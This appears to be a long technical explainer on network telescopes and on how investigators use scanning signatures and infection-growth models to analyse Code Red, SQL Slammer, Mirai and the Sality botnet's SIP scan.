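Fewer large telescopes remain, mainly because unused addresses have become valuable. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (Ismail, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found 28 telescope projects, 18 of which were believed to be still active. The paper also values a /19, which has 8,192 addresses, at nearly $396,000, or about $48 an address.

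The telescope at the University of California, San Diego once covered a full /8 but has shrunk to 63.56% of that size, according to Kempen and colleagues. It still covers about 10.7 million addresses. A machine scanning at Code Red's speed would take 37 seconds on average to reach it, up from 23 seconds at its original size.

Ismail, Hammad and colleagues (2025) report in *Merit Network Telescope* that Merit Network in Michigan cut its telescope from a /8 to part of a /13 in 2018. About 475,000 addresses remain, which would mean a wait of about 14 minutes. They call this a 60% reduction, but a complete /8 would have shrunk by 97%, so the telescope had probably used only a small part of its /8 before. CIRCL, an incident response center in Luxembourg, was still running a smaller telescope, a /18 (16,384 addresses), in May 2026, according to BSidesLuxembourg's conference announcement *Finding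 meaning in /dev/null* (2026).

Losing addresses may matter less than expected. In *Through a Smaller Lens*, Degen, Kempen and colleagues repeated a ten-year-old study with the reduced San Diego and Merit telescopes, and their findings were largely consistent with the original.

The recordings also have gaps. Merit's archive should contain one file for every hour, but 28,549 files, about one in six, are missing between October 2005 and June 2025. The paper on the archive lists traffic surges that overwhelmed the recorder among the possible causes. In San Diego, Männel, Mücke and colleagues (2025) used scans by outside organisations to check their telescope's data and found that some of the instruments were misconfigured (*Lessons learned from operating a large network telescope*).

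The addresses of the old telescopes are also widely known, so attackers can skip them. Kempen and colleagues tested how much this and other kinds of target selection matter. In April 2025 they rented 336 machines from five cloud companies, made sure the machines did not reply to any traffic, and compared the traffic they received with traffic at the San Diego telescope and at a recently built Dutch /16 whose location was not yet public. They counted 941,000 scanning addresses, and only 0.6% of them appeared in all three places.

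Much of this difference reflects size. A machine that scans at random at Code Red's speed would take about 13 days on average to reach any of the 336 cloud addresses. But size cannot explain the roughly 6,850 scanners that appeared only in the cloud. A source usually had to contact at least ten of the 336 addresses to count as a scanner there, and if it had been picking targets evenly, it would have hit about 300,000 addresses in San Diego in the same time. These sources must have been targeting cloud addresses or avoiding the telescopes.

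Scanners that appeared only at the San Diego telescope or only at the Dutch one most often tried port 23, which belongs to Telnet, an old remote login service that botnets of household devices attack. Those that appeared only in the cloud tended to try port 443, used for encrypted web traffic, and port 8443, often used for administration pages. Most scanners seen by the cloud telescope were on hosting companies' networks. That fits operators who rent servers better than a worm spreading among home devices, although hosted servers can be compromised too.

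Which addresses contacted a cloud site depended more on the company running it than on its location. Of all the addresses that contacted Google's site in Frankfurt or its site in Tel Aviv, 49% contacted both, compared with 25% for Google's and Microsoft's sites in Frankfurt. The averages were closer, at 35% for sites of the same company and 29% for sites of different companies in the same area. Each site had only one or a few machines, so the figures for single cities are rough.

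Cloud addresses are not truly unused either, because companies reassign them from one customer to another, and some of the recorded traffic was meant for earlier customers. Traffic per address fell from about 1,000 packets a day to under 800 during the study, as one would expect if systems trying to reach those customers gradually stopped.

Random scanning is impractical in IPv6, the newer address format, because its addresses have 128 bits. A machine sending 11 random probes a second would need about 800,000 years on average to hit a particular /48, a common size for one organisation's network. Scanners therefore work from lists and public clues, and a telescope receives traffic only if something draws their attention to it.

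Egloff, Hiesgen and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners and Their Adaption to BGP*, measured scanning traffic at four IPv6 telescopes. In the first 12 weeks, a /48 that sent no replies, inside a larger announced block, received 43 packets, while a neighbouring /48 that did reply received 3,416. The other two telescopes, which their owners had announced separately in the routing system, each received more than two million. The separate announcements don't explain all of this extra traffic, because one of these telescopes was far larger than a /48 and the other contained an address with a public domain name, which attracted half of all the scanners observed.

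The researchers then ran a cleaner test on the largest telescope. They split one half into ever smaller blocks, announced each block separately, and left the other half alone. The divided half received 286% more packets.

Other groups now advertise their IPv6 telescopes deliberately. *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* reports more than 600 million packets from 1,900 networks in ten months at a large telescope designed to attract scanners. CAIDA, the research center that runs the San Diego telescope, received funding in 2025 to build telescopes and honeypots for both IPv4 and IPv6 at many locations. Researchers can use these instruments to see who is scanning and for what, but nobody knows what share of an attacker's probes such a telescope receives. The formula for the expected wait therefore does not apply, and a machine's first recorded probe is weak evidence of when somebody broke into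 it.

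## Reading scans: Code Red's address list and Mirai's packet mark

Many of the machines that a network telescope records have nothing to do with the outbreak under study. To tell whether a worm is spreading, an investigator has to determine whether the scanning machines are themselves victims and whether they all run the same program. The probes can help if they show a *scanning signature*, a pattern that identifies the program sending them. In the first version of Code Red, this pattern was in the choice of targets, while in Mirai, a program that infected household devices in 2016, it was inside each packet.

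### Code Red's fixed list of targets

On Friday 13 July 2001, two network administrators sent logs of a wave of attacks to eEye, the company that had published the IIS flaw a month earlier. According to Maiffret (2001), in *Initial analysis of the .ida "Code Red" Worm*, the logs showed more than 5,000 IIS servers sending the exploit to other IIS servers. The attacking machines therefore ran the vulnerable software, as one would expect of earlier victims. The victims' web logs had no record of the attacks, because IIS logged a request only after processing it, and the exploit took over before that. The first useful evidence came from intrusion detection systems, which compare traffic with the patterns of known attacks.

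eEye's staff disassembled the worm and found that its "random" targets were the same on every machine. A pseudo-random number generator computes each number from the one before, so the starting value, or seed, fixes the whole sequence. Programmers normally take the seed from something that varies, such as the clock, but the author of Code Red had used a constant. Maiffret's first report describes a single list of targets. Moore and colleagues later found that each of the worm's hundred threads had its own constant seed, which produced a hundred partly overlapping lists.

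The effect was visible in their telescope, a /8 in San Diego, where the machines that were clearly infected all probed the same 23 of 16.7 million addresses. A few dozen new scanners would not have stood out against the usual background of 100 to 600 machines in any two-hour period. The researchers could still follow the worm from 12 July, when it began to spread, by selecting the machines that probed those 23 addresses.

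A random probe that lands in a /8 has about one chance in 730,000 of hitting one of 23 given addresses, so an unrelated random scanner would hardly ever hit one. A scanner that swept the whole block in order would hit all 23, but it would also hit the addresses in between.

The researchers then checked the pattern against the code. They used eEye's disassembly to rewrite the target-generating routine in C and computed the first thousand targets of each thread. The targets that fell inside the telescope were the same 23 addresses. They came between the 8th and 59th places in their threads, so a newly infected machine probed all of them within 15 minutes. Chance would also put about 23 addresses in the telescope, because the first 59 targets of a hundred threads make 5,900 addresses and a /8 contains one address in 256.

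Two machines infected with this version behaved identically even if they had never exchanged a packet, because each ran the same routine from the same seed. The shared list therefore proved that they ran the same program, but it did not show how the program had reached each machine. If an intruder had installed it on every server by hand, the telescope would have recorded the same 23 addresses. The evidence that victims infected others came from the exploits in the administrators' logs and the copying routine in the code.

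Because the list was fixed, machines near the top of it were attacked by every new victim, and eEye warned that the traffic alone could overwhelm them. Moore and colleagues note that restarting an infected machine removed the worm, which was held only in memory. The machine was likely to be infected again, however, because each new victim began with the same targets. In his *Full analysis of the .ida "Code Red" worm* (2001), Maiffret repeats a friend's suggestion that the worm's author might have owned one of the early addresses. Anyone who recorded the traffic to such an address could have compiled a list of most of the infected machines. By the evening of 18 July, administrators had reported probes from more than 12,000 machines.

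One administrator seems to have had such an address without knowing it. *Re* (Alet, 2001), a short reply on the same mailing list, describes a block of about 20 web addresses. Most had received around 20 attacks each, but one had received more than 3,500, from 2,150 different machines. Most likely, this address was on the list, and the few attacks on its neighbours came from the worm's second version, which had begun to spread the day before.

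The 23 addresses were no longer useful once that second version appeared. It differed from the first only in its seed, which now varied, so each copy probed different targets and the worm soon infected far more machines. A signature that depends on a programmer's mistake stops working when someone corrects the mistake.

### The mark in Mirai's probes

Mirai spread among home routers, cameras and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. Its operators used the infected devices to flood websites and other services with traffic. Each infected device probed pseudo-random addresses on ports 23 and 2323 for machines that accepted Telnet logins.

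Mirai's probes carried a mark because of a shortcut in its code. The opening packet of a TCP connection contains a 32-bit *sequence number*, which is normally random. The machine that answers returns this number plus one, so the caller can match the answer to its own packet. An ordinary program also records each connection it tries to open, which takes memory, and a cheap camera has little of it. Mirai kept no such record and instead used the target's address, which is also a 32-bit number, as the sequence number. A probe to 1.2.3.4, for example, carried the number 16,909,060, which is that address written as a single number. The bot could then subtract one from the number in any answer and compare the result with the address the answer came from.

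Anyone who records the opening packet can make the same comparison, so a passive telescope is enough to recognise Mirai. Staff at Merit, which runs the Michigan telescope, found the mark by reading Mirai's source code after Mirai's author published it in September 2016 (Merit, 2017). They then found the first Mirai scan in their stored records, dated 1 August, weeks before Mirai became known for its attacks.

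In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues looked for the mark in seven months of records from the same telescope, which then covered 4.7 million addresses. A random sequence number equals the target address about once in 4.3 billion (2^32) packets. The telescope received 370 billion packets, so about 86 should have matched by chance. The researchers found 116.2 billion matches, from 55.4 million source addresses.

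As with Code Red, changing addresses inflated this total, so the researchers instead counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour. They included only devices with an estimated rate of at least five probes a second across the whole internet, and treated a device as having stopped once the telescope had received nothing from it for 20 minutes. The 20-minute limit suits a telescope of this size. Mirai skipped about 340 million addresses, so roughly one probe in 840 would reach the telescope, and even the slowest devices counted would send it about seven probes in 20 minutes. The chance of receiving none from a device that was still scanning is less than one in a thousand.

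### The first hours

On 1 August 2016, a single address at DataWagon, a US hosting company known for tolerating abuse, scanned the internet from 01:42 to 03:59 UTC. The botnet appeared at 04:37, and 834 devices began scanning in the first minute. It had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. By the second day, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, Mirai accounted for half of all Telnet scans that the researchers' honeypots recorded.

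Both accounts say that Mirai doubled in size about every 75 minutes at first, but the counts do not fit this rate. At that rate, 834 devices would have grown by less than 10% in ten minutes, to about 910 instead of 11,000. Later growth was much slower than the stated rate, since going from 11,000 to 64,500 takes only two and a half doublings, or nearly eight hours for each. The published rate follows from assuming that a single device was infected at the start, because 16 doublings of 75 minutes take exactly 20 hours and lead to about 65,500 devices.

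The counts make more sense if the operator began with a prepared list. The DataWagon scan would have found the first targets, and the operator could then have infected them in bulk. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants*, a 2025 survey, also describes the starting point as a list of devices supplied by a central server. A sudden batch followed by slower growth fits a mixed outbreak.

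The population then stood at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, after some versions began exploiting a flaw in home routers through port 7547, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

### Were the scanning devices victims?

To answer this, Antonakakis and colleagues had to find out what the scanning devices were. They used Censys, a service that regularly connects to addresses across the internet and stores the text each machine sends in reply, its *banner*, which may contain the maker's name or the model. Mirai made this harder by closing Telnet and other services on a device as soon as it infected it. A Censys scan could also take more than a day, and by then another device might have the address. The researchers therefore used only banners that Censys had collected within 20 minutes of scanning activity from the same address.

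They obtained 1.8 million banners from 1.2 million infected addresses and identified the device's type, maker or model from 31.5% of them. Most of these devices were routers, cameras and video recorders. For example, cameras and recorders made up 36.8% of the banners from encrypted web pages, and routers made up 49.5% of those from file-transfer services. The remaining banners contained too little information to identify the device, so the mix of devices among them is unknown.

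The identified devices matched the passwords in the malware. The published version tried 62 pairs of user names and passwords, many of them factory settings of particular products, such as cameras from the Chinese maker Dahua. Dahua was also among the most common makers in the banners. This is good evidence that the scanning devices were themselves victims, since an outside attacker with rented servers would have had no reason to scan from cameras with the same weak passwords as the targets.

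Their location and speed supported this. Colombia had 1.7% of the world's Telnet devices before the outbreak but 14% of the infections on 21 September, while China had 22.5% of the devices and 6.5% of the infections. The difference may be because some vulnerable products sold better in certain countries. Most bots scanned at less than 250 bytes a second, which suggests weak hardware or slow connections. This is a low estimate, because a bot could interrupt its scanning to guess passwords or carry out an attack.

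The machines that scanned also attacked websites. On 21 September the bots flooded the site of Brian Krebs, a journalist who writes about computer crime. The security company Akamai supplied a sample of 12,847 attacking addresses, and 96.4% of them had also sent probes with Mirai's mark. For the attack a month later on Dyn, a company that runs part of the internet's address directory, the overlap was only 70.8%, so other machines may have taken part. Even the higher figure may be slightly too high, because an infected device could at some point have received an address that an unrelated attacker had used.

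### Bots that searched and servers that infected

A Mirai bot found new victims, and a separate program, the *loader*, infected them. When a device answered its probe, the bot tried up to ten username and password pairs, chosen at random from its list. If one worked, the bot sent the device's address and the password to the operator's *report server*. The loader then logged in to the device, identified its processor type, and made it download and run the matching version of the malware. The new bot deleted the downloaded file and began to scan.

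Mirai's spread was therefore partly centralized. Each new bot searched for more victims, as in a worm, but the operator's servers infected them. In the Morris worm, by contrast, each victim received its files from the previous victim. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that a bottleneck at the loader may be one reason Mirai grew more slowly than earlier worms.

An investigator might have concluded from the victims' downloads alone that one attacker was breaking in from a few servers, or from the scans alone that Mirai was a pure worm. Defenders could also disrupt the scanning and the infection separately. Cleaning infected devices slowed the search for new victims, while shutting down the report server or the loader would have stopped that operator's botnet from growing even if every existing bot kept scanning.

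### One mark, many botnets

Until the end of September 2016, Mirai's mark probably identified one operator's botnet. After the author published the source code, anyone could build a botnet whose probes carried the same mark. The researchers collected 1,028 samples of the malware and extracted 67 control server domain names and 48 different password lists. They then traced which domains had shared addresses and found 33 groups of control servers that had no infrastructure in common with one another.

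Some of these groups may have belonged to the same person, since one person can run two sets of servers. But some were clearly rivals. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control-server addresses that issued attack commands, and the malware killed competing programs on the devices it infected. The peak of 600,000 was thus a total for several botnets. Some bots with the same mark got in by guessing Telnet passwords, while others exploited the router flaw. An investigator who counted everything with the mark as one outbreak would have mistaken the spread of the code among criminals for the growth of a single botnet.

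More detailed traces can tell the operators apart. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* studies the competing botnets using 300 million break-in attempts recorded by a network of 7,500 honeypots, together with a design flaw in Mirai's random number generator. The password lists also helped, because operators changed the original list in different ways.

A missing mark does not rule out Mirai's descendants either. *Spoki* (2021), which studied scanners using a telescope that answers probes, found growing numbers of irregular opening packets without the exact mark. Its researchers suspect that newer malware had adopted Mirai's scanning method but avoided the mark. The 2025 survey also describes the basic method of finding devices as common to Mirai and all its variants.

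The mark was not unique to Mirai. In records from before August 2016, Antonakakis and colleagues found three sources whose probes carried it. Two had sent five packets between them, and the third was Team Cymru, a security organisation that regularly scanned port 443. Its machines were not infected but used the same number in their probes. They would have been easy to exclude by port and owner, though only because someone had looked for the mark in records from before the outbreak.

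Public scanning tools cause the same difficulty, because the people who use or copy a tool may have nothing else in common. SIPVicious is a free program for testing the security of SIP servers, which set up telephone calls over the internet. In 2010, two series of attacks on such servers sent requests similar to the tool's. In at least one, the attackers had probably modified its code. A defender who treated the request format as one attacker's signature would have grouped criminals with legitimate testers.

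### A scan by three million machines that was not a worm

Millions of infected machines can scan the internet without infecting anything. In *Analysis of a “/0” Stealth Scan from a Botnet*, Dainotti, King and colleagues describe a scan for SIP servers that the San Diego telescope recorded from 31 January to 12 February 2011. It came from 2,954,108 source addresses, which sent 20.3 million probes to 86.6% of the telescope's addresses. The machines belonged to Sality, a large botnet that had existed for years, and its operator had given them an additional program for the scan.

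The requests resembled those of SIPVicious, but with small differences that the researchers could use as a signature. For instance, the user name always had ten digits, and each source also tried to open a connection to port 80 on the same target.

The cumulative number of sources rose for almost the whole 12 days because the operator kept switching to other bots, though the rise could be mistaken for an infection gaining new victims. More than a million sources sent the telescope a single probe and never appeared again. The scan ended abruptly, and while it was at full strength the cumulative count grew nearly linearly, whereas a spreading worm's count would have grown at an increasing rate.

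The bots' targets were stronger evidence. Machines infected with the first Code Red all attacked the same addresses because each followed the same list independently, whereas the Sality bots divided up their targets. Their 20.3 million probes reached 86.6% of the telescope, with an average of 1.4 bots per address reached. Random targeting would have reached about 70%, with an average of 1.7 probes per address reached. The bots also moved through the address space in one common order for all 12 days, although new bots were constantly replacing old ones. Independent copies of a program cannot divide up targets like this, so some central system had to be assigning them.

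That order also made the scan hard to notice. The bots raised the first number of the address first, so the next target after 1.2.3.4 was 2.2.3.4, on a different network, rather than 1.2.3.5. At the height of the scan, a network of 256 addresses received only about 34 probes a day, usually each from a different source.

Egypt was almost completely cut off from the internet from 27 January to 2 February. Some Egyptian machines infected with Conficker, an older worm that scanned on its own, could still send packets out, although no replies could reach them. During the outage, the telescope received Conficker's probes from Egypt but none from the Sality scan. Egypt's Sality bots joined the scan only after the country was reconnected, which makes sense if they needed outside instructions before they could scan. The absence of Sality probes from Egypt also indicated that the scan's source addresses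 were genuine, because a forger would not have avoided Egyptian addresses during the outage.

The program confirmed this. Each bot contacted a fixed address to get one target address, probed it and 15 others by raising the first number in the address, and paused before asking for the next target. The program could also try to guess passwords on the telephone servers, probably to make fraudulent calls.

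The researchers also wanted to know whether the bots were scanning the whole internet or only the San Diego block. Many bots ran versions of Windows that numbered their outgoing connections in order from 1025 to 5000, then started again at 1025. By comparing the numbers on two successive probes from a bot, the researchers could work out how many other connections it had opened in between. A bot that scanned every /8 equally, with two connections for each target, would open 512 between one probe of the telescope and the next. The steady bots that the researchers could follow averaged about 570, which is consistent with scanning the whole internet if their owners were also using the machines for other things.

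### From a signature to evidence of spread

An investigator who finds a signature should first trace it to a particular piece of code, as researchers did for Code Red and Mirai, and look for it in records from before the outbreak. These steps show whether unrelated programs produce the same pattern.

The next check is whether the scanning machines had the flaw they were looking for. More than 97% of the Sality bots appeared to be Windows computers, but they were searching for telephone servers, so the scan was not recruiting more scanners of the same kind. The first Code Red allowed a stricter test because its list of targets was known, and any machine infected by another copy had to be on that list. Moore and colleagues found that the first three machines to probe their telescope were not on it, which suggested that somebody had infected them directly.

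The investigator also needs to see a targeted machine start sending out probes with the same signature. The Mirai researchers' honeypots collected programs but could not show this step, because the researchers had blocked nearly all outgoing traffic to protect other people's devices.

If the malware always comes from the same few servers, as it did with Mirai, the investigator should also look at who controls them.

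Finally, the investigator can cut an infected laboratory machine off from any outside control server while leaving it connected to vulnerable decoys. Code Red had no control server, so it would keep infecting the decoys. A Mirai bot would probably continue to scan and guess passwords, but without the loader the decoys would not be infected. A Sality bot would stop scanning for telephone servers when it ran out of assigned targets.

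## Fitting the infection timeline: Code Red and SQL Slammer

Machines that share a scanning signature run the same program, but they may not have infected one another. The timeline of an outbreak can help show whether they did. In a worm outbreak, infected machines do the scanning, so the rate of new infections depends on how many machines are already infected, and investigators can calculate the expected curve. Staniford and colleagues did this for the second version of Code Red. Researchers later applied the same model to SQL Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003.

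### The random-scanning model

Suppose that *N* machines on the internet have the flaw and that *I* of them are infected. Each infected machine sends *r* probes a second to addresses picked evenly from all 2^32, so together they send *r* × *I* probes a second. A probe causes a new infection only if it reaches a vulnerable machine that is still clean. There are *N* − *I* of those, so the chance is (*N* − *I*) / 2^32. Multiplying the two gives the number of new infections per second:

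d*I*/d*t* = *r* × *I* × (*N* − *I*) / 2^32

Zou, Towsley and Gong (2006), in *On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies*, derive the equation this way. Staniford and colleagues write it in terms of the infected share, *a* = *I* / *N*:

d*a*/d*t* = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*), where *K* = *r* × *N* / 2^32

Here d*a*/d*t* is how fast the infected share grows. *K* is the number of victims that one infected machine finds per unit of time at the start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still clean. The equation includes *a* because every infected machine scans, and 1 − *a* because a probe has no effect on a machine that is already infected.

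The solution is an S-shaped curve:

*a* = *e*^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + *e*^(*K*(*t* − *T*)))

In this formula *t* is the time, *e* is about 2.718, and *T* is the moment when half the vulnerable machines are infected. Long before *T*, the infected share grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2 / *K*, or about 0.69 / *K*. The worm spreads fastest at *T*, when it infects new machines at a rate of *K* × *N* / 4. After that, more and more probes land on machines that are already infected, and the curve flattens.

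The model assumes, not quite accurately, that *K* is the same for every machine and never changes, that every machine can reach every other, and that nobody patches or disconnects machines while the worm spreads. Staniford and colleagues checked the mathematics, but not these assumptions, by simulating a worm that sent 10 probes a second, with 300,000 machines vulnerable to it. The formula gives *K* = 2.5 an hour for that worm, and they got 2.6 by fitting the model to the simulation.

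An investigator can estimate *K* without knowing *N*. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line, and its slope gives *K*. Roessler (2001) pointed out in *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings* that the record of a fairly small network is enough.

### Code Red on 19 July 2001

The second version of Code Red began to spread at about 10:00 UTC. Moore and colleagues noted when each address sent its first probe and found exponential growth between 11:00 and 16:30. New infections peaked at about 2,000 a minute, and the total passed 359,000 addresses in less than 14 hours. They compared these data with a curve for 360,000 vulnerable machines, *K* = 1.6 an hour and *T* = 16:00. At its steepest, this curve gains 1.6 × 360,000 / 4 = 144,000 machines an hour, or 2,400 a minute, which is close to the recorded peak.

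Staniford and colleagues instead used the hourly number of probes that reached port 80 at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. A network receives a fixed share of the probes that a random scanner sends, so its hourly total rises in step with the number of infected machines, whereas a count of distinct addresses would have lagged behind. Their fit gave *K* = 1.8. The two values may not be fully independent, since Roessler attributes a figure of 1.6 to an earlier analysis by Staniford. Still, the model matched records from unrelated networks at nearly the same growth rate.

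People can easily misread an exponential curve on an ordinary chart because it seems to turn upward wherever the numbers first become large compared with the height of the chart, although it has no elbow. Five days after the outbreak, k claffy (2001), in *'we should all be uncomfortable with the extent to which luck..'*, told network operators to look for a "pretty ominous elbow" at around 15:00. Code Red's growth was exponential both before and after 15:00, so an investigator who took the elbow for a second wave of attackers would have been wrong.

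The curve is also a poor guide to when the worm was released. At *K* = 1.6, the first infected machine takes about 37 minutes on average to find a victim, and more than an hour in one case out of five. Rohloff and Başar, in *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*, simulated the same worm repeatedly from a single infected machine. The curves had nearly the same shape but could be hours apart. When the simulations started with half the machines infected, the curves were practically identical. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, ran 100 simulations of a similar worm. After four hours it had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile. Extending the curve fitted to Code Red back to a single infected machine gives a start time of about 08:00, two hours before the telescope recorded a change,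 but chance alone could have shifted that time considerably.

### Stop dates, patches and gaps in the data

Code Red's growth ended at midnight UTC because the program checked the date and spread only from the 1st to the 19th of each month. The final count of 359,000 is therefore not the number of machines the worm could have infected. An investigator without the code might have thought an operator had ordered the sudden stop. The worm's return on 1 August might have looked like a new attack, but Staniford and colleagues explain that machines with wrong clocks had kept spreading it.

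The number of probes reaching two /16 networks began to fall in the last few hours before midnight. The simple model cannot produce a fall because it assumes that infected machines never stop scanning, but more than 150,000 had stopped before the worm's stopping time. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) adds two effects to the model. People were patching, filtering or disconnecting both infected and clean machines, and the worm's own traffic was overloading some routers, which slowed its scanning.

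These additions lower the estimate of how far the worm had spread by 19:00 UTC. The simple model with *K* = 1.8 has about 98% of the vulnerable machines infected by then, while Zou and colleagues put the share at roughly 60%. Their curve follows the data better, but they chose the values of several adjustable quantities to make it fit, and they assumed a million vulnerable machines. They acknowledge that nobody yet had a way to determine such quantities in advance. The close fit is therefore weak evidence for the 60% figure.

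Faults in the instruments distorted the curve too. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, plotted three records of the outbreak separately. The count from the /8 telescope rose most steeply. The count from a router that sampled the same traffic rose more slowly, because sampling missed some probes and some of the router's reports were lost. The count from two /16 networks in Berkeley also rose more slowly, because they covered fewer addresses. Every flat stretch in the three curves was a period when the instrument collected no data. The campus filter cut off the telescope at 16:30, close to the peak, so nobody knows how long the rate of 2,000 a minute lasted.

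The August outbreak is a test of whether *K* can be used to estimate the number of vulnerable machines. Staniford and colleagues fitted *K* = 0.7 and concluded that the number of vulnerable machines was a little less than 40% of July's. Roessler, who used *K* = 1.6 for July, inferred that July had 2.3 times as many vulnerable machines as August. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of the August outbreak, or 77% of the July total. They had also been testing samples of the machines infected in July, and only about 32% had been patched when the worm returned. Something other than patching must have slowed the worm. Some internet providers had blocked traffic on port 80, which would lower *K* without repairing any machines, but none of these researchers measured that effect.

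### SQL Slammer and the limits of the network

SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It used a buffer overflow that Microsoft had already patched. Code Red had to open a connection to each target, and a thread that got no answer waited 21 seconds before moving on. Slammer sent its whole program in one 404-byte packet without waiting for a reply, so only the speed of the infected machine's internet connection limited how fast it could send probes. One machine sent 26,000 probes a second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000.

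In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that each infected machine at first found 7 ± 1 new victims a minute. They reported that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, and estimated that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Their fuller account, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), includes a fit to data from DShield, a project that collects logs from many networks. The fit gave *K* = 6.7 a minute and matched the data very closely until the probe rate abruptly levelled off.

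Slammer's probe rate levelled off because network links were full. After about three minutes, the worm was sending some 55 million probes a second across the internet. At the early average of 4,000 a second each, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million. About 14,000 machines at that rate could have produced the 55 million, so growth probably left the S-curve well before the worm ran short of targets. Newly infected machines shared crowded links with older ones and added little to the total.

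A falling probe count can also be misleading. Within an hour, many sites were discarding all packets sent to Slammer's port, 1434, and the recorded traffic dropped. The worm had infected almost every susceptible machine long before, so the filters did nothing to limit its spread. The most precise record of the first minutes, from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, has a gap that begins about 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak.

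### Doubling times that do not fit the model

The published doubling times for both worms are longer than the fitted growth rates imply. For Slammer, 7 infections a minute gives a doubling time of 0.69 / 7 minutes, or 5.9 seconds, but the published figure is 8.5 seconds. The Slammer researchers put Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes, but *K* = 1.6 an hour gives 26 minutes.

Both published doubling times match 1 / *K*, the average time an infected machine initially needs to infect one other, which is 8.6 seconds for Slammer and 37.5 minutes for Code Red. In that time the infected population grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, instead of 2, because newly infected machines begin to infect others at once. The two periods are easy to confuse because each original machine has, on average, infected one other after 1 / *K*. Moore and colleagues call 7 infections a minute "equivalent" to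 doubling in 8.5 seconds and do not show the calculation, so it is an inference that the published figures are 1 / *K* and not doubling times, though the match for both worms makes it likely. Calculating *K* from a doubling time of 37 minutes would give 1.1 an hour for Code Red, about 30% too low.

### Why nobody knows how many machines Slammer infected

The Slammer researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes and treated this number as a minimum because of two programming errors in the worm.

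To compute each new target, Slammer multiplied the last number by 214,013, added a fixed number, and kept the remainder after division by 2^32. If the added number is odd, this routine visits every address once before it repeats. Slammer's author apparently got the sign of the added number wrong. A second wrong instruction then mixed in a leftover value that varied between versions of Microsoft's software. The resulting added number was a multiple of four. Since 214,013 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by four, every number in the sequence had the same remainder when divided by four.

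That remainder carried over to the first of the four numbers in the target address. A copy of the worm that started at an address beginning with 10 could only probe addresses beginning with 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on. Each copy could reach at most a quarter of the internet, and many were confined to even shorter cycles.

The researchers' instruments effectively covered about one address in 16,384. If probes had been spread evenly, a machine sending 4,000 a second would have reached them in about four seconds on average. But a copy whose cycle did not include the monitored addresses would never have reached them. To count every victim, the researchers would have needed instruments in every cycle, for every version of the leftover value.

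The errors affected the estimate of the growth rate less. Each copy took its starting value from the number of milliseconds since its machine last booted, so different copies fell into different cycles. Across thousands of copies, every address was about equally likely to receive a probe, so the number of probes reaching a few networks still reflected the total across the internet. There was still a small chance that the monitored networks received more or fewer probes than others.

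### The same curve without a worm

A rising or S-shaped count does not require a worm. Suppose that one new attacker starts work every hour after somebody publishes a flaw, that each sends 1,000 random probes a second, and that the victims never attack anyone. In an hour, one attacker covers a share *c* = 1,000 × 3,600 / 2^32, or about 0.084%, of all addresses. After *t* hours there are about *t* attackers, and the share of vulnerable machines broken into is

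1 − *e*^(−*c* × *t*² / 2)

This share reaches 10% after 16 hours, 50% after 41 hours and 90% after 74 hours. The curve rises slowly at first, then faster, and flattens as targets run out.

With good data, an investigator could tell this curve from a worm's. In the example, the victims take about 2 hours to double from 1% to 2% and nearly 3 hours to double from 2% to 4%, whereas a random-scanning worm's doubling time stays almost constant at that stage. However, if the number of attackers grows exponentially, as it might when people pass a working exploit to one another, the number of victims does too, and this difference disappears.

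In their 2002 model, Zou and colleagues assumed that awareness of Code Red spread among computer owners much like an infection, and they used an epidemic equation to describe how people protected machines that were still clean. Attackers could quite plausibly learn of a flaw in the same way. Roessler notes that the logistic equation, which produces the S-curve, began in the nineteenth century as a model of population growth, and that researchers have applied it to the body weight of rats and the growth of sunflowers. The equation applies whenever growth is proportional both to how much has already occurred and to how much room remains.

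Real counts are rougher than either curve. After the React2Shell disclosure, for instance, the daily counts came from many separate attackers. A worm can also fail to produce the S-curve, as the first version of Code Red did.

Counting both attacking addresses and probes helps rule out some alternatives to a worm. In the Code Red data that Zou and colleagues examined, hourly counts of probes and distinct sources rose and fell together, and two separate networks recorded nearly the same pattern. A few central servers would have produced more probes without more sources. An operator gradually activating an old botnet could make both counts rise, so this comparison cannot prove that the new victims were doing the scanning.

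### Checking the growth rate against the code

Investigators can get stronger evidence by predicting the growth rate from the program. In a worm outbreak, *K* depends on the number of vulnerable machines and on how fast each copy scans. Investigators can estimate the scanning speed from the captured code, an infected laboratory machine or a single victim's traffic, without using the growth curve. There is no reason to expect separate attackers to produce a curve that matches the prediction, because their curve depends on when they learn of the flaw and how much equipment they use. It could take hours or months to rise.

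The following table makes this comparison for both worms. The predictions use the average scan rates and victim counts that the researchers reported.

| | Code Red, version 2 | SQL Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Probes per machine | 11 a second | 4,000 a second |
| Vulnerable machines | 360,000 | 75,000 (a minimum) |
| Predicted *K* | 3.3 an hour | 4.2 a minute |
| Fitted *K* | 1.6 to 1.8 an hour | 6.7 to 7 a minute |
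| Predicted doubling time | 12.5 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
| Doubling time from fitted *K* | 23 to 26 minutes | 5.9 to 6.2 seconds |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |

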